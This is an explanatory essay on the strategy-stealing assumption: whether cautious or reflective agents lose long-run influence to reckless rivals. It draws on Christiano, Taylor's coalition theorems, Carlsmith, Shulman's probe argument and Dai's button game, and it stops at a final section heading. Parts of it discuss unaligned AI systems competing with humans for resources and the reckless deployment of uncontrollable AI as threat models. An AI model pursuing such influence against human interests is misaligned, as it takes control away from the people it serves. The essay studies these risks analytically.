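# Strategy stealing in the long-run future: do less cautious agents gain a competitive edge?

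## What strategy stealing means, and what it would mean for caution to lose

The strategy-stealing assumption is a claim about groups with different values that compete for influence over the very long run. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, put it forward in a 2019 essay of the same name. In his example, unaligned AI systems, meaning systems with goals that humans do not share, control 1% of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99%. This head start does not guarantee humans about 99% of the future, because a small group that keeps growing faster than a large one will eventually overtake it, and the period in question runs to billions of years. The outcome depends on whether the AI systems can do something with their 1% that humans cannot do with any 1% of theirs.

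Christiano assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much flexible influence. If the AI grows rich by building factories, humans can build factories too, and if it settles other planets, so can they. If so, each 1% of the world's resources does roughly as well as any other 1%, so a 99-to-1 split at the start is still about 99 to 1 at the end. The same reasoning would apply to an even split, or to two human factions.

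Flexible influence means resources and power whose holder can decide later how to use them. The flexibility matters because humans do not yet know what they want from the long-run future. A machine that wants paperclips can plan to gather resources and then turn them into paperclips. Humans can copy every step except the last and keep the resources until they decide what to do with them. Christiano, answering a critic, distinguished between asking an AI assistant to start a car company because car companies are profitable and asking it to make money while ensuring that the person stays in control of the company and its profits. He had the second kind of request in mind. The assumption therefore includes a substantive claim, that a good plan for achieving some particular thing in the far future can be turned, without much loss, into a plan for keeping one's options open. If that is true, a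 group can compete now and work out its moral philosophy later.

### The argument about Hex

The term "strategy stealing" comes from combinatorial game theory, the mathematics of games like chess and Go, in which players take turns and hide nothing. The standard example is Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect their own two opposite sides with a chain of stones. A draw is impossible, since a full board always contains a winning chain for exactly one player. Around 1949, the mathematician John Nash proved that the first player can always win.

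The strategy-stealing argument for Hex is a proof by contradiction. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could then put a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow that strategy as if they were the second player. If the strategy ever called for the cell under the ignored stone, the first player would put a new stone anywhere else and ignore that one instead. An extra stone never hurts a player in Hex, so the first player would win too. The players cannot both win, so the second player has no such strategy. Because the game is finite and has no draws, the first player must have one, though the proof doesn't show what it is.

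Christiano's use of the term keeps little from the Hex proof except the symmetry, meaning that whatever one side can do, the other can do as well. Hex has two players who take turns until one wins outright, whereas the long-run future has many players who act at the same time and end up with shares of it. In the Hex proof, the first player copies an imaginary strategy to prove that it could not exist. Christiano's humans have to copy real strategies, which means noticing them, understanding them, and being able and willing to carry them out.

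The proof also depends on an extra stone never hurting the player who has it. It fails in chess because in some positions a player would rather not move at all. The corresponding assumption in a contest over the future would be that an additional resource never makes its holder worse off. That is usually true, but a weapon its owner would never fire can still provoke a first strike.

The Hex argument is a theorem, whereas Christiano offered his assumption as a rough approximation and spent much of the essay on ways it might fail. The closest thing it has to a formal basis is a pair of theorems by Jessica Taylor about coalitions in unit-sum games, where the players' shares always add up to one, and those theorems cover narrow cases.

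### Four kinds of caution

People who worry that cautious agents will lose ground often mean different things by caution. A group that is about to send probes to an unclaimed galaxy, while a rival prepares to do the same, could be cautious in several ways. It might hold back because its new engine has a small chance of causing a disaster that destroys everything within reach, or because it has not worked out what the probes should build when they arrive. It might have a safe engine and a settled plan, but refuse to build the fleet the fastest way because that involves breaking a promise or making workers suffer. Or it might only want to recheck its calculations.

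These are avoiding catastrophic risk, delaying in order to reflect, keeping moral scruples, and checking one's beliefs. A cautious agent, in the strict sense, gives up some chance of influence to avoid catastrophe or wrongdoing. A reflective agent spends time or resources working out what it should want or do before it acts. The same group may well be both, but caution and reflection can disadvantage it in different ways, and they leave it different scope for copying a rival.

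Flexible influence was designed for reflection. A group that wants to reflect can launch now and decide on the way what to build, so it is at a disadvantage only if some decisions have to come before the launch or if delaying them is itself a disadvantage. This doesn't help a group with scruples, because the strategy it would have to copy is the one it objects to. A group worried about catastrophic risk could copy a rival that gambles with everyone's survival, but a second gamble would add to the danger. Checking beliefs may not be a disadvantage on balance, since a group that miscalculates sends its probes to the wrong place. Whether checking helps depends on how quickly errors harm the agent that made them, and in a contest decided by one early, irreversible move, that harm may come too late to affect the outcome.

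### Waste that everyone regrets, and losses that someone wants

In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values would survive long competition with other values. He first set aside two easier worries. The first is that human workers cannot compete with advanced AI. He thinks this is plainly true but beside the point, since capable machines could still work on behalf of human values, much as a hired guard protects someone else's children. The second is the technical difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Even if someone solves that problem, good values might still be at a disadvantage because of their content.

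He separates two problems that he thinks people too often confuse, including in *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander's well-known essay on destructive competition. The first is negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than some available agreement would. An arms race is the familiar example. Another is a race to colonise space in which each party wastes vast resources on getting ahead, though all of them would prefer to go slower. The economist Robin Hanson called this burning the cosmic commons. The second problem is a failure of the strategy-stealing assumption, in which competition puts good values at a disadvantage even if no resources are wasted.

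Suppose two groups each hold 50 units of resources, and each uses up 20 in an arms race, leaving both with 30. Each still has half of the total, so strategy stealing has worked, but both are poorer. Suppose instead that one group takes 20 units from the other, using a method that the other refuses to use. They finish with 70 and 30. The group that refused is as poor as it was after the arms race. Both groups in the arms race would sign a treaty they could trust, but the group that now has 70 units has no reason to want one.

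Carlsmith regards negative-sum competition as in some sense the easier problem because nobody wants the waste it causes, even though coordination to prevent it may be hard to achieve.

He lists several ways strategy stealing could fail. An agent may have deontological constraints, such as rules against lying or theft that hold whatever the gain, while its rival has none. The most competitive strategy may itself involve suffering, tyranny or grave risk, which only one side minds. He adds that a hundred years of success for liberal societies is fairly weak evidence about which political arrangements are most competitive. Agents with good values may have to protect something fragile, such as biological human beings. Some agents may not care whether their descendants share their values, so they don't have to use resources to prevent drift, as others do. Some values may be easier to persuade people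 of. He also lists locust-like values and a simple lack of reflection or caution.

An audience member objected that many of the asymmetries on this list could favour either side. Carlsmith partly agreed, since in constructing a failure he gets to choose the rival, which he called a little like cheating. A bad agent might also have rigid rules, or frail bodies of its own to defend. Nor should anyone expect all possible values to be equally competitive. An agent that cared only about solving some extremely hard computation, for example, would have to spend its resources very differently from everyone else. It makes more sense to ask whether one's own values are a disadvantage against the rivals that are likely to appear. By that test, lack of caution deserves more attention than its place on the list suggests, because any rival in a hurry could be careless, while only one with unusual desires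 would have locust-like values.

### The careless and the locust-like

Carlsmith suggests that less reflective or less cautious agents may have a competitive edge "even if they're making mistakes by their own lights". He imagines a competitive strategy that involves a great deal of suffering. An agent that never thinks about the suffering goes ahead, though it would have been appalled if it had thought about it. A reader's comment under the talk gives a race to launch space probes as an important example, since people who want to reflect first could fall behind those who don't. Carlsmith treats this kind of mistake as a failure of rationality more than of values, because the agent has ordinary aims but serves them badly.

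Locust-like values are his label for values that prize growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. He pictures an agent that arrives in a new galaxy and burns it as fast as possible to reach the next one 1% sooner. A paperclip maximiser would think this mad, because it wants the galaxy for paperclips. It would therefore be open to a deal in which nobody burns galaxies. The locust would refuse, since the burning is what it wanted all along. (Later in the same session he regretted the word, which makes the agents sound like pests, and wondered whether "power maximiser" would be better.)

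So the careless agent and the locust can behave identically, but if they stopped to think, the careless agent would change course and the locust would still endorse what it was doing. Unlike the locust, the careless agent has reasons of its own to welcome evidence, argument or an agreed delay, even if it has not noticed those reasons yet, so a rival might use any of these to change its behavior.

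It would be unsafe, though, to rely too heavily on the careless agent's readiness to change its mind. If the irreversible part of the contest is over before the agent starts to think, that readiness is worth little to those it has displaced. An agent that pursues growth as a means for long enough may also come to want growth as an end, and Carlsmith suspects that competition pushes in that direction.

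### Losing influence and ending up worse off

An agent's share of influence is how much it controls relative to others. Whether the agent is worse off depends on its values and on the whole outcome, including what its rivals do with their shares and whether anything survives. This distinction matters a great deal except in unit-sum games whose players care only about their own shares, where players can destroy nothing and can do badly only by holding less.

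Suppose a group controls half of all resources and values the future in proportion to its final share. A bold strategy has a 60% chance of raising that share to 70% and a 40% chance of destroying everything for everyone. A cautious strategy would leave the group with 45% for certain. The bold strategy has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42, and the cautious one 0.45, so by its own values the group should be cautious, even though it will lose influence. Someone who looked only at surviving worlds would see bold groups with 70% and cautious groups with 45%, and might conclude that caution had been a mistake.

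The case for caution is stronger if the group also places some value on resources its rival controls. If it values them half as much as its own, the cautious strategy yields 0.45 plus half of 0.55, or 0.725, while the bold one yields 0.6 × (0.7 + 0.15), or 0.51. Caution is then clearly better by the group's own values, even though the group gives up influence.

Gains in influence can mislead in the same way. The careless agent in the previous example may take 70% of a galaxy and fill it with something it would find horrible if it looked closely. By its own values, it would then have done better with 50% and a considered plan. Christiano's opening case has a version of this problem. Treating 99% of the influence as 99% of the achievable value assumes that the remaining 1% is merely lost to humans. Someone who expected the unaligned systems to use their 1% for torture would reject that assumption.

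## The view that cautious agents can keep their share by copying their rivals

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano took the reasoning behind his 99-to-1 example from Jessica Taylor, who had worked out what a coalition can secure in a contest over a fixed prize. Her theorems give the conditions under which that reasoning is exactly right.

### Dividing a fixed prize

In a symmetric unit-sum game, every player chooses an action from the same list. The players' actions determine each player's share of the prize, together with some fact about the world that the players may not know, such as which of two rocket engines works better. No share is negative, and the shares always add up to one. The game is symmetric if two players who swapped actions would also swap shares, leaving everyone else's share unchanged.

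A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together. Its policy is their rule for choosing, which may involve chance ("toss a coin, and all play red if it lands heads"). Taylor's Theorem 2 applies to a coalition that contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than one. If the coalition knows the policies of everyone outside it, it has a policy that gives it at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

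The proof treats everyone outside the coalition as one rival group. That group contains at most 1/k of the players, so the coalition is large enough to form k − 1 groups of the same size. Any members left over can follow any policy. Each of the k − 1 groups follows the rival's policy, randomizing independently. Because the rules treat players alike, these groups and the rival all have the same expected share. Those k shares cannot add up to more than one, so the rival's expected share is at most 1/k, and the coalition gets the rest.

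If k = 100 and there are 100 players, 99 are in the coalition and one is outside. Each of the 99 copies the outsider, so every player expects 1% of the prize and the coalition expects 99%. If k = 3 and there are nine players, six are in the coalition and three are outside. The three outsiders may be using a strategy that needs a team, with one member scouting while the other two build. The coalition copies this strategy by forming two teams of three. Each of the three teams then expects a third of the prize, so the coalition expects two thirds.

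The coalition doesn't have to know which engine works, because if its rival has good reason to bet on one, the groups that copy the rival make the same bet. The coalition also doesn't have to be better organised than its rival, because each copying group only needs to coordinate its own members. This helps because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, and a plan that relied on 99 groups keeping a shared secret would be fragile.

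Taylor's other theorem shows that a minority has no such protection. Suppose each player picks one of a thousand passwords, and those who picked the most popular password divide the prize equally. A majority coalition can draw a password at random and have all its members use it. An outsider will match it one time in a thousand, so the majority expects at least 99.9% of the prize. The outsiders could copy the majority only if they learned its password before choosing their own. So cautious agents can rely on Taylor's result if they start out with at least half of the players, but not if they are a small group among careless rivals.

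### How a majority can lose

The guarantee in Theorem 2 rises in steps. Half of the players can secure half of the prize, two thirds can secure two thirds, and three quarters can secure three quarters. A coalition with 60% of the players falls between two steps, so it is guaranteed only half, and in some games no policy can secure more.

In one five-player game, each player picks red or blue, and whoever picked the less common colour wins. Each loser pays one unit and the winners divide the payments equally, so the game is zero-sum. Three of the players form a coalition against the other two, who agree that one will pick red and the other blue.

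If all three coalition members pick blue, they and one rival each pay one unit to the rival who picked red. That rival gains 4 and the other loses 1, so the rivals are 3 ahead and the coalition is 3 behind. If two coalition members pick blue and one picks red, the three blue players each pay one unit and the two red players receive 1.5 each. One rival gains 1.5 and the other loses 1, so the rivals are 0.5 ahead and the coalition is 0.5 behind. Swapping the colours gives the same results. The majority coalition therefore loses whatever it does, even if it sees the rivals' choices first.

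Adding one to every player's result and dividing by five turns this into a unit-sum game. The coalition's best outcome is then exactly half of the prize, although it has 60% of the players. Copying works for two coalition members, who do as well as the two rivals if they pick different colours, but the coalition's third member has no partner and loses to both pairs. With more colours, a game of the same design can limit a coalition of 199 players to half of the prize against a group of 100. That coalition has just under two thirds of the players, and one more member would raise its guarantee to two thirds.

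This weakens the theorem when the two sides are of similar size, but it hardly affects Christiano's example, where a coalition with 98.5% of the players can still secure 65/66 of the prize, or about 98.48%. Even in closer contests, the problem arises only if strategies can't be scaled down. If a group half the size of the rival could run a half-sized version of the rival's strategy and gain half as much, the coalition would have no players left over. The colour game rules that out, and some real contests might too, for instance if a space fleet below a certain size achieved nothing.

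### Bank accounts and distant stars

The real world has no rule that makes its players interchangeable, so Christiano needs other reasons to expect strategy stealing to work. He reasons that the long-term outcome depends on which outcomes are possible and how much influence different preferences have. He thinks present decisions hardly affect what is possible, because that depends mostly on facts about distant stars, which nobody can yet influence. Faster colonisation would bring more resources within reach, but he doesn't expect the difference to be large, because our decisions change the date of colonisation by decades, while astronomical events take billions of years. Extinction aside, our decisions would therefore mainly affect the relative influence of different preferences.

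He also expects groups with different preferences to eventually approach efficient outcomes, where no change would make everyone better off, because they would all have reason to agree to such a change. He admits that this isn't obvious, since bargaining can fail. But together these two steps supply a rough substitute for Taylor's fixed prize. If nobody can do much about what the universe contains, and the parties eventually stop wasting it, they only have to settle how to divide it.

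Much of a preference's influence comes from the resources of those who hold it, and gathering resources looks like the easiest thing to copy. An aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one and save the profits for different goals.

Other strategies are harder to copy. People may prefer to work with those who share their values, and so pass influence to one another. Others can do the same, but they will gain as much only if their own values are at least as common. A majority can therefore copy this strategy from a minority, but not the reverse, and Taylor's theorems give the same result. Christiano's most awkward case is a parliament with obscure rules, where a procedural manoeuvre happens to favour one set of values and no equivalent favours the other. He suggests that whole groups might still copy each other if they keep the option of setting up a different parliament, though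 he is unsure even of that.

Humans also want things other than long-run influence. Suppose the AI with 1% of the world's resources spends everything on the future, while the humans spend a tenth of their 99% on it. The AI then accounts for about 9% of all spending on the future. Christiano treats this as a one-time advantage, because the funds each side has set aside for the long term can then grow in the same way. A majority might also recover some of the loss by taxing savers. This works if the humans reinvest the returns on their fund. If they consumed nine tenths of the returns each year, they would keep falling behind. Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and AI risk, objected that even a single loss could be serious, because people might conclude on reflection that they should have saved much more.

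### Acquiring now and deciding later

A reflective agent can copy its rivals only if it can gather resources before it knows how it will use them. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Christiano argues that any agent that cares about the future has reason to do so. He imagines wanting to fill the universe with happy people while somebody else wants to fill it with copies of themselves. Making people happy immediately would let the other party expand unchecked, so he would first match its expansion or work with others to stop it. He therefore sees no reason for natural selection to favour the selfish party.

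Christiano offered two explanations for why history doesn't look much like this. The first is that animals don't plan backwards from distant goals, so the lineages that spread are those whose immediate drives happen to make them spread. Similarly, human organisations that value growth for its own sake expand easily, while others struggle to expand as a means to other ends without compromising their values. The second explanation is value drift. Parents cannot reproduce their values exactly in their children, and a foundation has to hire staff to last, who slowly pull it back towards the values of the people it can hire. Christiano thought both obstacles might disappear if humans learned to build organisations or machines that plan over long periods and pass on their values accurately.

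He argued that selection would favour patience under those conditions. Suppose two investors start with equal wealth and both earn 5% a year. One spends 4% of their wealth each year and the other spends 1%, so their fortunes grow by about 1% and 4%. After a century, the patient investor has about 95% of their combined wealth. This is encouraging for reflective agents, who have an extra reason to save while they decide what to buy, but only if they keep earning in the meantime.

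Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term future, made this argument about space colonisation in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012). He imagines two civilisations that begin to colonise an otherwise empty region at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives. The Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and then start creating happy lives.

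Shulman suggests that a better purpose would slow a civilisation's expansion only because its probes would have to carry slightly more data. He assumes that both sides use self-replicating probes, which travel to a star, build more probes from local material and send them on. Each probe needs an AI, star maps and a large library of technology, which might take up many exabytes. An instruction to produce welfare eventually might add one part in a billion to that data. Since the engines and factories would far outweigh the data, he suggests that the instruction might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians, whose probes carry the instruction, would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Chance events such as meteorite impacts would make far more difference. These figures are not based on an actual probe design,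 but even if the handicap were a million times larger, the gap would be only 10,000 light years, a tenth of the width of our galaxy.

The instruction doesn't have to specify what to build. Shulman notes that it could tell the probes to follow later orders sent out behind the frontier. On this argument, a reflective group that launches first only postpones its reflection. But it must settle a few things before launch, including who may issue orders and how a probe will recognise a genuine one. These questions are moral and political as well as technical, and a mistake could be permanent because the probes might not recognise an order meant to correct it.

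Shulman then addresses several ways the Locusts might still pull ahead. A tiny handicap matters little in our universe because distant galaxies are receding as it expands. Probes can reach only those within some billions of light years, so the race ends before the gap becomes significant. In a universe with resources extending forever in every direction, the same handicap would be fatal. After a trillion trillion light years, a penalty of one part in a trillion would become a gap of a trillion light years, and the faster civilisation would have enclosed the slower one. Copying errors might also turn Eudaimonian probes into something more like Locusts. Shulman expects such errors to be many orders of magnitude rarer than biological mutations, since computers can compare redundant copies and correct mistakes.

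Shulman also considers burning resources for speed. A Locust colony behind the frontier might take whole solar systems apart for a tiny chance of helping the leading probes. The Eudaimonians would at first match this wherever it made a noticeable difference, because a larger territory would eventually support more happy lives. As the accessible universe filled up, extra speed would gain them less and less, so they would stop, and they would have no reason to burn the last systems they settled. Shulman accepts that there would be some waste and that the Locusts would get a share, but he claims that an even split without waste could still be half as good as having everything.

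Robin Hanson agreed in a comment that a civilisation could do this if it first competed as aggressively as the rest, but thought it would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Another commenter replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. That seems right about the probe, but the civilisation that launches it still has to foresee the contest, agree to enter it and resist using up its gains early. It may have to do all this before it has any machine that plans so well.

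One reader of Christiano's 2013 essay objected that the argument assumes humans will build planners with stable values before much more evolution occurs, that these planners will be altruistic, and that they can compete successfully with other kinds of agents. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, and put the chance of handling that transition well at between 50% and 90%. He was less worried about competitors that cannot reason about the future, which he thought could win in the long run only through an irreversible victory such as killing everyone else. This is a large exception, because patience helps an agent only if the contest continues long enough for it to benefit.

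### Greenblatt's narrower claim

Wei Dai has also complained that people cite strategy stealing as though Taylor's theorem covered the real world, when technological races are obviously not zero-sum. Competitors can destroy things as well as win them, and he thinks this gives the more reckless party an advantage. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that if people had almost completely solved alignment, the situation would be mostly unit-sum for longtermists, because they care mostly about resources over the long run. He allowed a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a region of space falls into a lower energy state and the change spreads at close to the speed of light, destroying whatever it reaches.

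The argument depends heavily on both conditions. Without alignment, humans who tried to copy a rival's use of advanced AI would hand their resources to a system with other goals, and Greenblatt agrees that strategy stealing then fails. The restriction to longtermists matters because whether a contest is unit-sum depends on what the players care about. A war that killed millions and delayed space settlement by fifty years would be a catastrophe to anyone who cares about the people alive at the time, but it would barely change the total for someone who counts only the stars that a civilisation eventually controls.

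The claim is therefore less reassuring for people with ordinary values than for single-minded longtermists. Greenblatt himself adds that copying might in principle require very unpleasant defenses, such as living in a sealed shelter and limiting contact with outside ideas. Most people would hate living this way, though an agent that cares only about long-run resources would readily accept it.

Dai replied that colonisation might still resemble a tragedy of the commons, because those who burn more resources could claim more territory. Greenblatt's best guess was that a small fraction of available resources would be enough to send an enormous number of probes at close to maximum speed, so burning more would gain little, but he said he hadn't looked into the question seriously and might be entirely wrong. If he is wrong, the contest isn't close to unit-sum even for longtermists who have solved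 alignment, unless the competitors agree not to burn the resources.

### What copying requires

Taylor's proof assumes that the players are in interchangeable positions, but what an agent should do to gain resources depends on where it is and what it already has. If a rival mines the asteroid nearest to it, its competitors could try to do the same, but they may not have an asteroid nearby. Taylor suggested reading the "actions" in her game as ways of turning one's circumstances into a plan for gathering resources, though she noted that it isn't obvious how to extract such a method from another agent's conduct so that someone elsewhere can use it. Symmetry is more plausible for plentiful, interchangeable resources such as money, energy and stars than for unique ones such as the only good launch site or a decisive patent.

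The proof assumes that the total to be divided is fixed. If the total could shrink, the copying groups would still do as well as their rival, by symmetry alone, but doing as well as the rival might be worth nothing. Suppose a rival's strategy carries a 1% risk of destroying everything, and 99 groups of the same size copy it, each adding an independent 1% risk. All hundred groups still have equal prospects, but the chance that anything survives has fallen to about 37%. Groups that value survival wouldn't copy such a strategy, and the theorem no longer guarantees their share if they don't. The assumption of a fixed total therefore matters most to a cautious agent when the rival's strategy is dangerous.

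Copying also takes knowledge and ability. An unsigned essay, *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, gives the example of a hedge fund that mistakenly gave $100,000 of its $1 million to a competitor. The fund can split the remaining $900,000 into nine smaller funds that each invest as the competitor does, so in expectation it should keep 90% of the combined wealth. But hedge funds guard their methods, so it may never learn what the competitor is doing. Even if it learns that the competitor trains a machine learning model on past prices, it may have no engineers who could build one.

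According to the essay, the more a group knows about a strategy, the less skill it needs to carry it out. With the competitor's source code and data, the fund could run the model without expert engineers. A very skilled fund could do equally well with no more guidance than "make money". Cautious agents can therefore keep up either by learning their rivals' methods in detail or by being skilled enough to find equally effective methods themselves.

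Christiano mainly had the second of these in mind. In discussion with Dai, he explained that strategy stealing doesn't usually involve actual stealing. He hopes that alignment research will produce AI systems that serve humans and are as good at finding ways to gain influence as any unaligned system. Humans with such systems wouldn't need to spy on a rival, because their own AI would work out from the same facts which resources are worth having.

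Dai doubted that this would work if humans kept making the important decisions. He compared it to playing chess against a superhuman AI. The human can see that the opponent is getting better positions but cannot do the same without handing every move to their own AI. Christiano replied that the human's AI should be pursuing what the human would want on reflection. If the human expects other agents' resources to prove more useful, an AI that serves the human well would seek them too. If that is right, a group can follow strategies that none of its members understands. But it has to trust its AI's judgement on matters it cannot check, and people whose caution consists in checking before they act will find that hard to accept.

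Either method can fail when there is too little time to respond. Competitors have plenty of time to respond to a business strategy that works for decades, but a surprise attack may be over before anyone else knows that it was an option. The ability to plan an equally good attack would then not help the victims.

### Stopping a rival instead

Christiano himself says that strategy stealing "isn't really true", but he thinks it is a good enough approximation that people can basically act as if it were true and consider the risks from its possible failures separately. He wanted such an approximation because it gives alignment research a more modest target. AI systems would not have to know what humans ultimately value, as long as they let humans compete for influence and decide later.

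The accuracy of the approximation depends on how large the exceptions are, and he offers judgements about their size more than estimates. He thinks unaligned AI is the most important exception, doubts that recklessness matters much, and has no strong view about how much harm threats and hard bargaining could do. Someone who disagreed with him about one or two of these could accept the rest of his argument and still expect cautious agents to lose.

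He also points out that a large majority doesn't need to copy a minority that is doing something bad, because it can stop it. If 1% of the world starts building a reckless engine, the other 99% can shut the project down without building one of their own. They can also stop a minority from gaining ground by unscrupulous means. This is especially useful against strategies that cautious agents refuse to copy, since a majority would often want to forbid those strategies. But the majority has to notice the project in time and agree to act, and each member may prefer to leave enforcement to the others. Rivals of roughly equal strength can't count on stopping each other without losses they would be unwilling to accept.

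## The view that less cautious agents have advantages that cannot be copied

Two rivals with the same strength and options can still fare very differently, because one of them would find the other's victory tolerable. Wei Dai invented a small game to show that this can happen even between consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results and so have no scruples about how they win.

### Dai's button game

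Players A and B compete for a prize that at most one of them can win. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2, and the outcome in which both lose at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and the other two outcomes at 0. So A would much rather lose to B than have both lose, while B is indifferent between A winning and both losing.

A moves first and can press a button, pass, or surrender, which makes B the winner. Pressing the button ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B gets the same three options, and pressing the button gives B the 60% chance of winning. If B also passes, each has a 50% chance of winning.

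We can solve the game by starting with B's choice. If B gets the button, pressing it is worth 0.6 × 3, or 1.8, to B. Passing is worth 0.5 × 3, or 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing, so B would press. A can foresee that B will press if A passes, which makes passing worth 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, to A. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3, or 1.8, to A, and surrendering is worth 2 for certain. A therefore surrenders, and B wins without pressing the button.

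A's decision depends on v, the value it places on B's victory. Pressing gives A 1.8, passing gives 0.6v, and surrendering gives v. Surrendering is better than passing whenever v is positive, and better than pressing whenever v is more than 1.8. If A did not care whether B won (v = 0), it would press the button and win three times out of five. It would have less reason to hold back than an A that surrenders, but no more skill or power.

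It is a little misleading, then, to say that A cannot copy B, because A can press the button and would then have as good a chance of winning as B. Read literally, as a claim about which strategies exist, the strategy-stealing assumption holds in this game. But the assumption is supposed to reassure A that it will keep its share of influence, and it can't do that if A would have to act against its own values to keep it.

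Dai attributes the result to the game not being unit-sum. The players' payoffs add up to 3 if A wins, 5 if B wins and 0 if both lose. In a unit-sum game, A would lose whatever B gained, so A could never prefer to give B everything. A's surrender also destroys nothing, and no other outcome would be better for both players, so an agreement to avoid waste would not improve A's position.

The result depends on how likely the button is to work. B presses only if the chance is above one half, and A surrenders only if it is below two thirds. A's caution therefore loses it the contest only when the chance is between those two figures, as Dai's 60% is. If the button worked 99% of the time, A would press it first. If it worked 40% of the time, B would leave it alone, A would know that and pass, and each would have an even chance of winning. The range widens as A comes to value B's victory more highly,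 and it disappears if A values B's victory at less than 1.5, which is half the value it places on its own.

B's attitude toward A's victory matters just as much. If B valued that victory at only 0.7, passing would be worth 1.85 to B and pressing 1.8, so B would pass. A would then pass too, because an even chance of either victory is worth 2.5 to A. A fairly small concern for the other side is enough to stop both players from pressing the button.

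### Whether surrender counts as defeat

A ends the game with no influence, but it was right to surrender by its own values, since surrendering was worth 2 and the best alternative was worth 1.8. Advising A to be bolder would therefore be a mistake.

A still does worse because its rival is reckless. It gets 0.5 less than the 2.5 it could have expected against a B that would also have passed, while B gets 3 instead of the 1.5 it would have got in an even contest. A's choice hardly seems a mistake, but A was certainly unlucky, and B benefits from that. Whether this counts as a defeat for A depends on whether we compare its result with what it could have done or with what it could have hoped for.

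Surrendering can also be a mistake if A overestimates the value of B's victory. Suppose A thinks a world run by B would be worth 2, but would discover after long reflection that it is worth 1. A has then given up a gamble worth 1.8 for something worth 1, and it cannot reverse the decision. It also could not have waited to find out, because passing would have handed the button to B. The game is therefore worse for an A that is unsure of its values than for one that has merely decided to be careful.

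A's caution prevents disaster in Dai's version partly because A moves first. If B had the button first, it would expect A to pass on its turn. Waiting would then be worth 1.5 to B and pressing 1.8, so B would press. A's expected payoff would be only 1.2, and there would be a 40% chance that both lost. A's willingness to give in would come too late to help, unless A could promise in advance to surrender on its turn.

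### Which of the eleven failures concern caution

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Lukas Finnveden sorted most of them by cause in a comment under the essay, listing some twice because they have more than one cause.

| Why copying fails | Failures on Christiano's list |
|---|---|
| Some goals are easier to pursue than others | It may be easier to align AI systems (1) or institutions (3) with goals that are easy to check, and groups with simple goals may coordinate better (9). Human fragility (4) and persuasion (5 and 6) belong here in part. |
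| The contest is not zero-sum | Some agents can gain by threatening destruction (7) or by being reckless (8). |
| People want more than long-run influence | They want to stay alive (4), to keep in touch with the world without losing their minds (5 and 6), and much else besides (11). |
| Unsorted | Values drift over generations (2), and actions may affect simulated worlds (10). |

The failures in the first row mostly have little to do with caution. An agent with a simple, measurable goal can build machines and find allies more easily, whether it is hasty or careful. Caution in the strict sense, which concerns catastrophe, falls mainly under the second row, as does Dai's game. Scruples and the wish to live well in the meantime fall under the third. Acting without reflection has no row of its own, but it can make any of the other problems worse.

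The sorting also limits what Dai's game can establish. One reader told him that, by their count, only two of Christiano's eleven failures arise because the contest isn't unit-sum. Showing that the long-run future was almost unit-sum would therefore answer Dai's example but not most of Christiano's list. In a poll attached to the essay, 23 readers gave their probability that strategy stealing is a good enough approximation to act on. The median was 28%, and Finnveden's own figure was 21%. A small poll of forum volunteers is weak evidence about the future, but most of them seem to have found Christiano's list of exceptions more convincing than his conclusion.

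### Recklessness

The eighth way Christiano thinks strategy stealing could fail is that some agents may not care whether the world is destroyed, and so can use productive but dangerous strategies that cautious agents avoid. Less cautious agents could also gain an edge by taking lesser risks, such as making early commitments that help them bargain but might sacrifice part of the universe.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, he doubts that this matters much because causing human extinction on purpose seems much easier than causing it by accident. Fewer people are trying to kill everyone than are merely careless, but he thinks the difference in numbers is too small to outweigh this. He adds that this depends on technology and could change, and that he could easily be wrong about it even today.

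This argument is about what is likely to end the world, and it doesn't directly address who gains influence if the world survives. In Dai's game, B takes everything and no disaster occurs. But Christiano's reason is indirectly relevant. If it is hard to kill everyone by accident, few ways of gaining wealth or power carry much risk of doing so, and cautious agents can copy nearly all of them, just as A would press a button that worked 99% of the time.

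But the most obvious candidate for a productive and dangerous strategy is to deploy a powerful AI system before anyone knows how to control it. That would presumably come under alignment, the first failure Christiano lists and the one he considers most important. His low estimate for recklessness therefore seems to cover only the remaining cases. Someone who counted this case as recklessness could accept all his other judgements and still rank recklessness near the top.

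Dai objected that some people want to kill everyone, for example to end suffering, and might build AI systems to do it. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage, and thought the case might deserve its own heading. Such people have no use for influence once everyone is dead, so they aren't competing for it in the ordinary sense. But cautious agents still have to spend resources guarding against them.

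Finnveden describes a reason for recklessness that doesn't require such unusual values. A low risk of extinction is a public good, since everyone benefits from it whether or not they contribute. A small group has less reason to contribute than a large one, so it may gain a disproportionate share by taking risks while others are careful.

Suppose each group cares only about its own expected share of the future. A group with 1% can double its share by a method that has a 10% chance of destroying everything. Taking the gamble raises its expected share to 0.9 × 2%, or 1.8%, so it does. A group with 99% would turn down a similar gamble, because even if it would get everything in the case of survival, its expected share would fall to 90%.

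If the small group gambles six times and wins each time, its share goes from 1% to 64%. The chance that the world survives all six gambles is about 53%. In the worlds that survive, the group that started with 99% has 36%, even though it never made a mistake by its own values and was cautious because it already had so much. A group that large would have good reason to stop the gambling after the first round, so the example works best where the large group cannot see what the small group is doing or cannot reach it.

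### Scruples and the wish to live well now

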